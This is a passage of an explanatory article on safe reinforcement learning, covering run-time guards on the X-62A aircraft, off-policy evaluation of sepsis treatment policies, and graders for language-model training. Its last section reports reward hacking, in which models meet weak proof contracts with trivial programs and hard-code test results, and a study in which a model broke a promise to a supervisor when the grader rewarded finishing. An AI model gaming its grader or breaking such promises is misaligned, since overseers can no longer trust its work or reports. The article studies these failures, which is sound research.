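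In April 2026, the X-62A intercepted a crewed jet 27 times in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The agent used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the agent also locked onto the target itself, which people had done in the earlier dogfights. A second programme that month tested updated safety constraints on another company's agent. Neither article gives the training method, the number of failed attempts or the results for the updated constraints.

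### Changing an action as little as possible

A guard that switches completely to the backup interrupts whatever the aircraft was doing. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It assigns a number h to each state, which is zero or more wherever the system is safe. Unlike the V of a Lyapunov certificate, h does not have to fall or rise steadily. It may fall, but only at a rate in proportion to its present value:

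dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant.

Suppose a robot is x metres from a wall and can change its speed instantly. Let h = x and α = 0.5 per second. The robot may then approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. If the policy outputs 3 metres per second at 4 metres, the guard reduces this to 2, the closest permitted speed. It would leave an output of 1 metre per second unchanged. In general, the guard finds the permitted action u that minimises (u − policy's action)².

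Because the car's brakes are limited, a better h than the distance x is the distance left minus the stopping distance. At 1 metre from the wall and 10 metres per second, h = x is still positive, but the car can no longer stop in time. Aircraft usually have no such simple formula, so Singletary and colleagues have the guard simulate a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state many times during the flight. The value of h is then the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, provided the path also ends in a safe condition.

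They tested this guard on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180°. The guard blended the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh).

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the limit. If the pilot rolls left at 20° per second while the backup would roll right at 40°, the aircraft rolls left at 5° per second when λ is 0.25 and right at 10° per second when λ is 0.5. Blending requires less computation than finding the smallest possible correction, which it does not do.

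The pilot tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its permitted airspace and between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet. It exceeded the 4 g limit on acceleration by a fraction of a g, but the researchers counted all 14 tests as successes. For this limit, the guard only capped the command, and the aircraft overshot because its real control system was more complicated than the model. The guard also began to act fairly far above the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it.

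A better backup manoeuvre would let the guard intervene later. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a backup to bring the system quickly into a small region where a simple controller is proven safe. The learned backup needs no proof of its own, because the guard simulates it from the present state and accepts that state only if the simulated path is safe and reaches the region in time. A poor backup therefore reduces the set of states the guard accepts, but does not make those states unsafe.

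Yun and colleagues then train the main policy with the guard in place. They report 100% safety both in keeping a vehicle in its lane and in flying a loop with a four-rotor drone whose state has ten variables. Older methods must calculate the whole safe region in advance, which becomes impractical with this many variables. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are known exactly and contain no random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that the system starts in the permitted region, and that the controller acts often enough.

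### Shields from temporal logic

Some rules concern the order of events and not a single quantity such as distance. Temporal logic expresses them with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually". The gearbox rule against two shifts in a row becomes

always (shift → next (not shift)).

A program can turn this formula into a guard called a shield. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, trace shields to the Simplex architecture, an earlier design in which a simple controller backs up a complex one. The program first converts the rule into a small state machine, here with the states "free to shift", "just shifted" and "rule broken". It then combines the state machine with a model of the car, so that each combined state includes the speed, engine revolutions, gear and whether the car has just shifted.

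The program then works backwards from the states that break a rule, much as Greenwood and Song's model checker does. But because the shield can choose actions, a state counts as lost only if every available action could lead to another lost state. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a lost state.

Suppose the car is accelerating in third gear at 4,500 revolutions per minute, and a downshift would raise this to 5,900. One step later the engine would pass its limit of 6,000 unless the car shifted up again, which would break the rule against two shifts in a row. A monitor that checked only the current action would allow the downshift, since it breaks neither rule itself. The shield blocks it because it would leave no safe action for the next step.

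A shield that forbids every possible violation may block almost every action if the system behaves randomly. RECREG instead allows a small total risk. If the limit is 5% over a run of 100 steps, each action may carry a risk of at most 0.05%. An action's risk is the probability of ever breaking the rule if the policy takes that action and a backup policy controls every later step. If the risk is higher than the limit for one action, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

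The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designers know. If they know the transition probabilities, and every starting state is safe enough under the backup, the limit holds from the first step of training. If the system has to estimate the probabilities from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns the risks directly, without a model, Goodall and Belardinelli prove only that the method eventually converges. Their experiments on small problems agreed with the theory. On larger problems, with neural networks, the method had fewer violations than similar methods, which is a weaker result than keeping violations below a proven limit.

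### Restricting the policy to safe choices

Designers can also do without a monitor by giving the policy only safe actions to choose from. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a hovering drone. The policy repeatedly chooses a controller from a fixed list, for example a fast one after a large disturbance and a gentler one near the target, rather than commanding the rotors directly.

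Switching between controllers can make the system unstable even if each controller on the list is stable on its own. Suppose controller A changes the state (x, y) to (2y, 0) and controller B changes it to (0, 2x). Either one, used alone, brings every state to (0, 0) within two steps. But if the state starts at (0, 1) and the policy alternates between the controllers, beginning with A, the state goes to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and keeps growing without limit.

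Tsai and colleagues therefore require one Lyapunov function V that works for every controller on the list. Whichever controller the policy chooses, V cannot rise above a set level, so the drone's tracking errors stay within their bounds. This guarantee holds for every policy that chooses from the list, including one that picks at random while exploring.

A controller that is safe on its own may have to be left off the list because it does not share the same V. The proof also assumes that the model of the drone is correct and that the rotors never reach their maximum thrust. Tsai and colleagues tested the effects of wind, sensor noise and model errors only in simulation. "Safe" here means only that the tracking errors stay within bounds, so the proof does not cover an obstacle in the drone's way.

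### Wrong models, caution and dependence

All these guarantees can fail if the guard uses a wrong model or wrong measurements. If a wet road halves the car's braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. A guard that triggers the brakes 15 metres from the wall, the distance calculated for a dry road, does so too late, and the car hits the wall at about 7 metres per second. If the speedometer reads 9 metres per second when the true speed is 10, the guard calculates a stopping distance of 12.6 metres and acts too late even on a dry road.

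Designers can assume the worst case, but the guard then interferes more often. A guard that always allows for a wet road permits only 7.5 metres per second at 15 metres from the wall, even on a dry day when 10 would be safe. On the X-62A, Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing near the floor by giving the pilot less control there, but they considered the pilot's control more important.

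A guard can also weaken the policy it protects. If the guard is active during training and the reward is the same whether the guard or the policy brakes, the reward does not encourage the policy to brake. The policy also gets little experience close to the wall. If the guard then fails on a wet road, the policy is unlikely to prevent a crash. A policy trained without the guard may not learn to avoid triggering it. InnoCube's first policy, for example, had not learned to stay below the speed at which it would be shut off. Djebko and colleagues later added a penalty that began at half that speed, which encouraged the policy to keep a margin below the limit.

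The main argument for guards is that they are much easier to verify than policies. The car's switching condition is one line of arithmetic, and a short proof covers every speed and distance. InnoCube's policy passes 39 inputs through three layers of 64 units, while its Safety Cage compares a few readings with fixed limits. An engineer can check a guard's limits one by one and measure the quantities they depend on, such as how hard the car can brake on a wet road.

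The guard also stays the same when the policy changes. An official told FlightGlobal that the X-62A team could use flight data to update an agent and fly it again within hours. That would hardly be possible if each version needed its own proof of safety.

This advantage shrinks as guards become more capable. The X-62A's automatic guard needed a simulated turn and a model of the aircraft with eight state variables, and SMARLA's monitor is itself a learned predictor. A guard also enforces only the limits that someone has written down. Astrobee's guard prevented a possible collision but could not dock the robot.

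Finally, the guard needs a safe backup. A satellite that still generates power while tumbling can switch its controller off, and a car can usually stop. An aircraft needs a backup that can fly it, because it cannot stop in the air, and the guard must act while there is still enough height and space for the backup to take over.

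## Sepsis treatment: judging a learned policy from past patients

Critically ill patients have no safe default treatment, because withholding a drug can do as much harm as giving it. Researchers therefore try to estimate how well a learned treatment policy would work before any patient receives it, using records of patients whose doctors chose the treatment themselves. The best-known such policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues present in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

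Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids to raise the blood pressure and, if these are not enough, vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that over 40% of patients who need vasopressors for septic shock die in hospital, and that experts still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

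### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues learned the policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital, recorded in the public database MIMIC-III. They summarised 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, in four-hour periods covering up to 72 hours. A clustering algorithm grouped these summaries into 750 states. Each of the two drugs had five dose levels, including zero, which gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99.

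The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another in 80% of the records, and used these counts to estimate the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used policy iteration to find the best policy for this model. They repeated the procedure 500 times with different samples and clusters, and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit on the remaining 20% of records.

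They then estimated its value on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, where the outcome was survival to discharge. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, and the doctors' was 56.9. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate.

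Ignoring the discount, a value of V corresponds to a death rate of (100 − V)/200. A value of 84.5 would therefore mean that just under 8% of patients die, compared with the 16.4% who died in hospital. Allowing for the discount makes the implied rate lower still. More than halving the death rate would be an extraordinary advance. Komorowski and colleagues note that every attempt in the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with a new treatment had failed.

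### Estimating the value from other people's decisions

A gearbox learner can find out what a bad shift does by trying one. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which trains a newer policy on the same database, rules out this kind of trial and error on live patients. The records don't label the best dose either. They give only the dose a doctor chose for each period, which may not have been the best. The paper measures how often its policy agrees with the doctors, so a policy would score lower for improving on their decisions.

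Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data collected under another. Its most common form, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would probably have chosen.

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state. Doctors gave treatment A to 80 of them, of whom 60 survived, and treatment B to 20, of whom 18 survived. The new policy would choose A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Each patient who received A therefore counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times, and each who received B counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. The estimated survival rate is

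(0.25 × 60 + 4 × 18)/100 = 87%,

compared with 78% under the doctors.

For a series of decisions, the probability of a patient's whole history H under a policy π is

p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The factors P describe how the patient's body responds, and they are the same whoever chooses the treatment. Let μ be the doctors' policy. Dividing the probability of H under π by its probability under μ cancels every P, as well as the starting probability, and leaves the weight

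w(H) = product over t of π(aₜ | sₜ)/μ(aₜ | sₜ).

The expected outcome under the new policy is the sum of p_π(H) R(H) over all histories H, where R(H) is the total reward. Since p_π(H) = w(H) p_μ(H), this equals the average of w(H) R(H) over patients treated by doctors. The estimate from N patients is therefore (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ.

Evaluating the policy from past patients doesn't require a model of the disease. But the doctors must sometimes have chosen each action the new policy might choose, and the recorded state must include everything that influenced both their choice and the outcome.

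### How few patients decide the result

If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to make each of five recorded choices, the patient's weight is 2⁵ = 32. If it is half as likely each time, the weight is 1/32. Suppose that 30 patients out of 1,000 have a weight of 32 and the other 970 have a weight of 1/32. The 30 patients account for 97% of the total weight. If one of them who survived had died, the estimated survival rate would fall by 3.2 percentage points, whereas one more death would lower the unweighted survival rate of 1,000 patients by 0.1 points.

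The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted patients. In the example it is about 32.

A policy that recommends a single action in each state is even harder to evaluate, because a patient's weight drops to zero the first time the doctor does something else. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time, only one patient in 8,192 still matches after 13 decisions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the effect with a policy of this kind, also learned from MIMIC-III with 750 states. Only about 25 of their 3,855 test patients had a nonzero weight. These patients were also untypical, staying for 3.7 four-hour periods on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167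 patients.

For the evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy to take the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so no patient's weight is exactly zero. But if the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other actions, and doctors are equally likely to choose any of the 25, a single disagreement between doctor and policy makes a patient's weight over 2,000 times smaller than an agreement would.

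They also used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. Gottesman and colleagues found that estimates without this correction could be many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100, and they take this as a reason to distrust the corrected estimates too.

Larger databases do not necessarily solve the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, had 44,894 patients but an effective sample size of 93.6.

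### A policy of never treating anyone

One way to test an evaluator is to give it a policy known to be bad. The 2018 paper included estimates for a policy that never gives either drug, and Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy usually scored higher than the doctors. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same fault in one of their own estimators. The only patients who match such a policy are those to whom doctors gave neither drug, mostly because they were less ill.

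Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician benefits in a similar way. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but has little effect on the score of a policy that would have chosen a different treatment. A policy that differs from the doctors on hard cases is therefore barely evaluated on them.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agree in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the estimate for the no-drug policy is misleading, but deny that the estimate for their own policy has the same fault. If it did, they say, the policy would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the policy was not simply avoiding treatment. It does not show whether typical patients determined the policy's score, which depends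 on the distribution of the weights. The independent test on 128 hospitals reduces the optimiser's curse from choosing among 500 policies, but a flaw in the estimator would affect both tests.

### Unrecorded reasons and thin data

Doctors also act on information that isn't in the database. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid loss that no one can record. A program may recommend more fluid when the doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

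Suppose 200 patients have the same recorded state, but doctors can see that 100 of them are sicker. They give a drug to 80 of the sicker patients and to 20 of the others. Among the sicker patients, 40% die with the drug and 50% without it. Among the others, 5% die with it and 10% without it. The records then show 33 deaths among the 100 treated patients and 18 among the 100 untreated, although the drug helps sicker and less sick patients alike. Importance sampling would estimate an 18% death rate if nobody received the drug, but the true rate is 30%. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

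The same problem undermines the finding that patients whose doses matched the recommendations died least often. Gottesman and colleagues plotted this relationship for their learned policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment, and the curves looked very similar. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so any policy that usually recommends a low dose appears to be right.

A policy can also look good because doctors have rarely tried what it recommends. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively and many still die, so the algorithm rated rarely tried treatments as potentially better. The AI Clinician's minimum of five observations limits this error but does not remove it. Even if all five patients survive, the binomial upper bound on the death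 rate is 45%.

The choice of states also affects the learned policy. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same data into 100 clusters from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only about 26% of treatment choices.

### Survival or blood pressure as the reward

Jeter and colleagues objected to a reward based only on survival, since fluids and vasopressors act on blood pressure within hours. Their version of the policy would have left one patient untreated through several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model, trained only on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that one patient is weak evidence. They also cited trials in which improving short-term measurements led to worse survival.

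They conceded that four-hour periods are coarse. If a patient's blood pressure falls and a vasopressor restores it within one period, the average pressure may look normal, and the algorithm may learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, advise readers of such studies to ask whether the algorithm had all the information doctors used, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future. They expect the method to be most reliable for refining existing practice, because a policy close to what doctors already do matches the treatment of more past patients. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that their system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

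### Hazards in the recommended doses

Evaluators can recognise some dangerous recommendations without estimating survival. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds to minutes, so doctors change the dose gradually. A sudden drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sudden rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) trained a policy with a published deep reinforcement learning method. They counted how many of 2,160 test patients would have had their dose changed between zero and the highest level in one step.

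| Policy | Patients with a sudden change | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 57 (2.6%) | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Redesigned policy | 170 (7.9%) | 8.07 |

The original policy did not take the size of the dose change into account. Jia and colleagues added this as an input and put a penalty for large jumps into the training loss. As printed, the penalty depends only on which action has the highest score, so a small change in the network's weights usually leaves it unchanged. The penalty would then have no effect on ordinary training, and the new input may account for most of the improvement.

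The redesign removed about three quarters of the estimated advantage over the doctors. That estimate relies on a model fitted to the same kind of records, so the lost advantage may not have been real.

A later paper by Jia, Lawton and colleagues, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), places this hazard in a wider analysis. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine learning engineers went through each step of treatment using the guidewords "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect". With "omission", for example, they identified the hazard that a patient receives no vasopressor. They dropped "early" because researchers are still studying whether earlier vasopressors help.

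They found 19 possible causes of sudden dose changes, including a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error, a badly chosen reward and a doctor who trusts the computer too readily. To study the last cause, they proposed that the doctor write down a dose before seeing the recommendation. The main requirement was that the policy's sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". This sets no numerical limit, so it is unclear whether 8% is close enough to 3%.

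### Four unsafe scenarios

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS, the assurance method used for the delivery vehicle's safety case, to the AI Clinician. Clinical experts defined four unsafe decisions. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid the patient has. The table gives pressures in millimetres of mercury.

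| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Recorded cases of the condition | Doctors' unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure and central venous pressure both low | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

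The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than the doctors in three scenarios, with no significant difference in the third row of the table. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision. Across 984,269 recorded decision points, they counted 21,489 unsafe decisions by doctors, 20,079 by the original policy and 18,929 by the retrained policy, which made 12% fewer than the doctors.

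The doctors' figures are not error rates. Festor and colleagues found that doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, perhaps deliberately. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need high blood pressure. The data also probably included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. The significance test treats decisions as independent, although many concern the same patient.

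All the policy's rates, such as its rate of sudden dose changes, come from patient states that resulted from the doctors' treatment. They might be higher or lower in the states that the policy's treatment would produce.

A penalty only discourages unsafe recommendations. A run-time guard could have blocked all 18,929 of them, because each unsafe scenario can be detected by a simple test on recorded numbers. Someone would still have to decide which dose to give instead, and allow for patients who need an exception.

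This study's estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors are hard to believe. If the final rewards were still +100 and −100, a value of 0 would mean that about half the doctors' patients died, but 18.9% of patients in the original MIMIC-III data died within 90 days. An estimate so far from the known result for doctors is weak evidence that the policy would save nearly everyone. The values for the two policies are also based on different rewards, and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls direct comparisons of that kind ill-posed.

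### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have improved the estimates but still rely on past patients. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, learned a policy for steroid doses from one database and tested it on another. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses two estimators to evaluate policies based on language models. One predicts outcomes by regression and may fail on treatments that are rare in the data. The other also uses importance weights and may fail when a few patients carry most of the weight. Agreement between the two makes both problems less likely, but an unrecorded reason for treatment can bias both estimates in the same direction.

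Another policy, from the OVISS study, decides when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor. It recommended starting vasopressin earlier than doctors usually did, and patients whose treatment followed this pattern had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. In CHEST Physician's *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study supports earlier vasopressin, which guidelines already favour, but does not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than doctors. The comparison is retrospective, so the lower odds may also reflect other differences between the patients.

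Researchers have also begun to study how doctors respond to AI advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares critical care physicians' choices with experts' ratings of the possible treatments, and with what would have happened if the physicians had always followed the AI. This tests the combination of doctor and policy, which is what a hospital would use, but it does not test the effect on patients.

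A May 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective. According to the review, decision support is appropriate at this stage, but stronger evidence is needed before any system treats patients without supervision.

Randomised trials can test the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. The protocol *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* randomly assigns patients to either less fluid with early vasopressors or more fluid first. However, doctors choose the individual doses, so the trial would not validate a learned policy's recommendations, whichever group did better.

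Before testing the policy in a trial, a hospital could run it silently alongside normal care. This would reveal missing data and hazardous recommendations, but not whether patients would live longer. If the policy really cut deaths from 16.4% to 8%, a randomised trial with about 235 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a more plausible reduction of two percentage points with the same probability would take about 5,100 patients in each group.

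## Language models trained by reinforcement learning: checking the grader

A developer can have a language model attempt the same programming task thousands of times and score every attempt, whereas a hospital cannot let a learned policy treat thousands of patients to see which doses work. Because data are not scarce for the language model, the main thing to check is the evaluator that produces the scores, which developers call the grader.

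A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token, and the reward usually comes once, at the end. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a reference answer, while reinforcement learning trains it to write whatever earns a high reward, so a good answer need not resemble any reference.

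Developers use several kinds of grader:

- Unit tests run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones.
- Proof checkers accept or reject a formal proof.
- Reward models are networks that learn from people's choices between answers and predict which answers people would prefer.
- Other language models score answers against written criteria.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes how training moved from reward models based on human preferences to "verifiable rewards", which come from a fixed check such as a unit test or a proof checker.

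A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer each prompt several times. Each answer then receives an advantage, (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If one answer in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each failed answer is −0.38. If two pass, each has an advantage of only 1.73. Training makes the tokens of passing answers more likely and those of failed answers less likely, and it reinforces a passing answer most strongly when passes are rare, whether that answer is a clever solution or a trick. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

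The gearbox had a written specification as well as a reward. For a language model, the grader is usually the only precise statement of the task used in training, because nobody can write down everything that makes an answer helpful or a program good. Any mistakes in the grader therefore become part of the specification the model is trained to meet. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely write the expected test results into their code, train on test data or play down problems to score well.

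### Training a model to write verified programs

Proof checkers should be among the hardest graders to fool. Tan used one to train a model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which each piece of code has a contract. The contract's "requires" clauses limit the inputs, and its "ensures" clauses set conditions on the result. An automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every permitted input.

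The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming exercises that other researchers had translated into Dafny. Tan used 618 for training and held back 265 for validation. Each prompt gave a description, a contract and an empty method for the model to fill in. The reward had three stages:

- 1 if the program built, passed the proof check and passed the anti-cheating checks
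- 0.1 if it built and passed the anti-cheating checks, but the solver could not prove it correct
- 0 otherwise

The small reward for a program that builds gives some guidance to a model that almost never writes a provable one. The anti-cheating checks compared the contract in the model's output with the original. Without this comparison, a model could replace "the output is sorted" with "true", or add a clause that permits only empty lists. The checks also rejected a command that switches verification off and another that makes the solver assume something false, from which it can prove anything.

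After about 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward had risen sharply. Tan later repeated the experiment on tasks filtered for quality.

| Tasks | Validation reward before training | Best validation reward | Final validation reward | Final training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
| Filtered | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 | 0.090 |

These rewards can be higher than the pass rates because a failing program can earn partial credit of 0.1. A validation reward of 0.539 means that 53.9% of programs passed if no failing program earned the partial credit, and 48.8% if all of them did.

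Tan treats the gap between 0.752 and 0.539 as a sign of overfitting, since the model had gone through the same 618 tasks about 13 times. The fall from 0.581 to 0.539 is weaker evidence because it amounts to about 11 of 265 tasks, and because 0.581 was the highest of roughly a hundred measurements, so the optimiser's curse probably inflated it.

### Contracts that require too little

The validation tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, and the same grader scored them, so a fault common to both sets would raise the reward on both. Tan therefore read the model's programs for five validation tasks and found two ways the model had earned full reward without solving the task.

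In a task called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result be zero or more, and the model's program always returned zero. In a task about the area of a farm, the prompt defined a function called RemainingFarmArea as ab − a − b + 1, and the contract required the result to equal that function's value. The model's program just called the function.

Both programs meet Tan's definition of a strict success, which requires a program to pass the proof check, preserve its contract and avoid forbidden commands. Before training began, someone had translated the Cowbell Packing exercise into a contract that left most of it out. As with the Lean proofs of evolved controllers, the proof was correct but covered only the statement given to the checker.

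A contract can easily omit a necessary requirement. For example, if a contract for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program can satisfy it by overwriting every number with zero. The contract must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

Unlike the cowbell program, the farm program gives the right answer, so a user would lose nothing by running it. But it is almost no evidence of whether the model can work out an algorithm. A developer could accept it if the goal is to get correct programs, but not if the goal is to measure or teach programming skill.

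Tan's inspection covered only five of the 265 validation tasks, so it does not establish how much of the reward came from weak contracts. A held-out grader, which plays no part in training, could help measure this. The original APPS exercises come with test cases, and a program that always returns zero would soon fail them. The farm program would pass them, so someone has to read the contract to find that kind of fault.

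### Repairing the tasks

Tan filtered the tasks by having another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate each one for difficulty, for how well its contract matched the description, and for how much of the solution the contract gave away. This left 1,149 tasks from a wider collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks. Only 196 (29%) of the 677 tasks from APPS remained. The filter still allowed contracts that gave away a little of the solution.

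Training on the filtered tasks produced much lower rewards, and the early gains did not last. Tan concludes that reward had become harder to earn but a better sign of real ability. The final rewards of 0.097 and 0.090 are also consistent with nearly every program building and none passing the proof check, which would give an average just under 0.1. Tan had already noticed in the first run that the model was drifting towards programs that merely built. Removing weak contracts would not stop a model from learning to earn only the partial credit for building.

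In a third experiment, Tan used a larger model with 30 billion parameters and gave it up to four attempts at each task, showing it the verifier's error messages after each failure. A success on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75^(t−1), so a first-time success earned 1 and a success on the fourth attempt about 0.42. The penalty for changing the contract or bypassing verification was now 0.5. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after.

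The rise from 5.4% is a fairer estimate of what training added than the rise from 9.7% to 31.1% given in the thesis's summary. The 9.7% is the smaller model's final reward after one attempt, including partial credit, so the summary's comparison mixes two models and two measures.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that writes a useless program for a weak contract may have learned only that short programs often pass. It may also have learned a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this second tendency reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

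Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that marks every difficult test as "skip" out of habit is hacking its reward without reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, and is then indistinguishable from a model that does what its developers intended.

To separate the two, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the models further on invented articles and textbook passages that presented a false preference as fact. Stating the false preference in the prompt would not have been reliable, because a capable model may recognise it as a test.

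One experiment concerned two ways of writing the same operation in Python, a list comprehension and a for-loop. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. A second copy received the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the study, defines the measure as

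grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second copy).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its users would have a negative gap. If the documents merely made the model more likely to use comprehensions in general, both rates would rise by about the same amount, leaving the gap largely unchanged.

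The researchers applied this method to checkpoints, copies saved at different stages, from one OpenAI training run of its o3 model. The run trained the model for capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from early to late checkpoints, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional European law, so the late model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

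A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
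|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the 87% rate in the table before it saw any of the documents. Its 9% rate in the other condition depended on what the model believed about the grader, though it would look like honesty to a tester.

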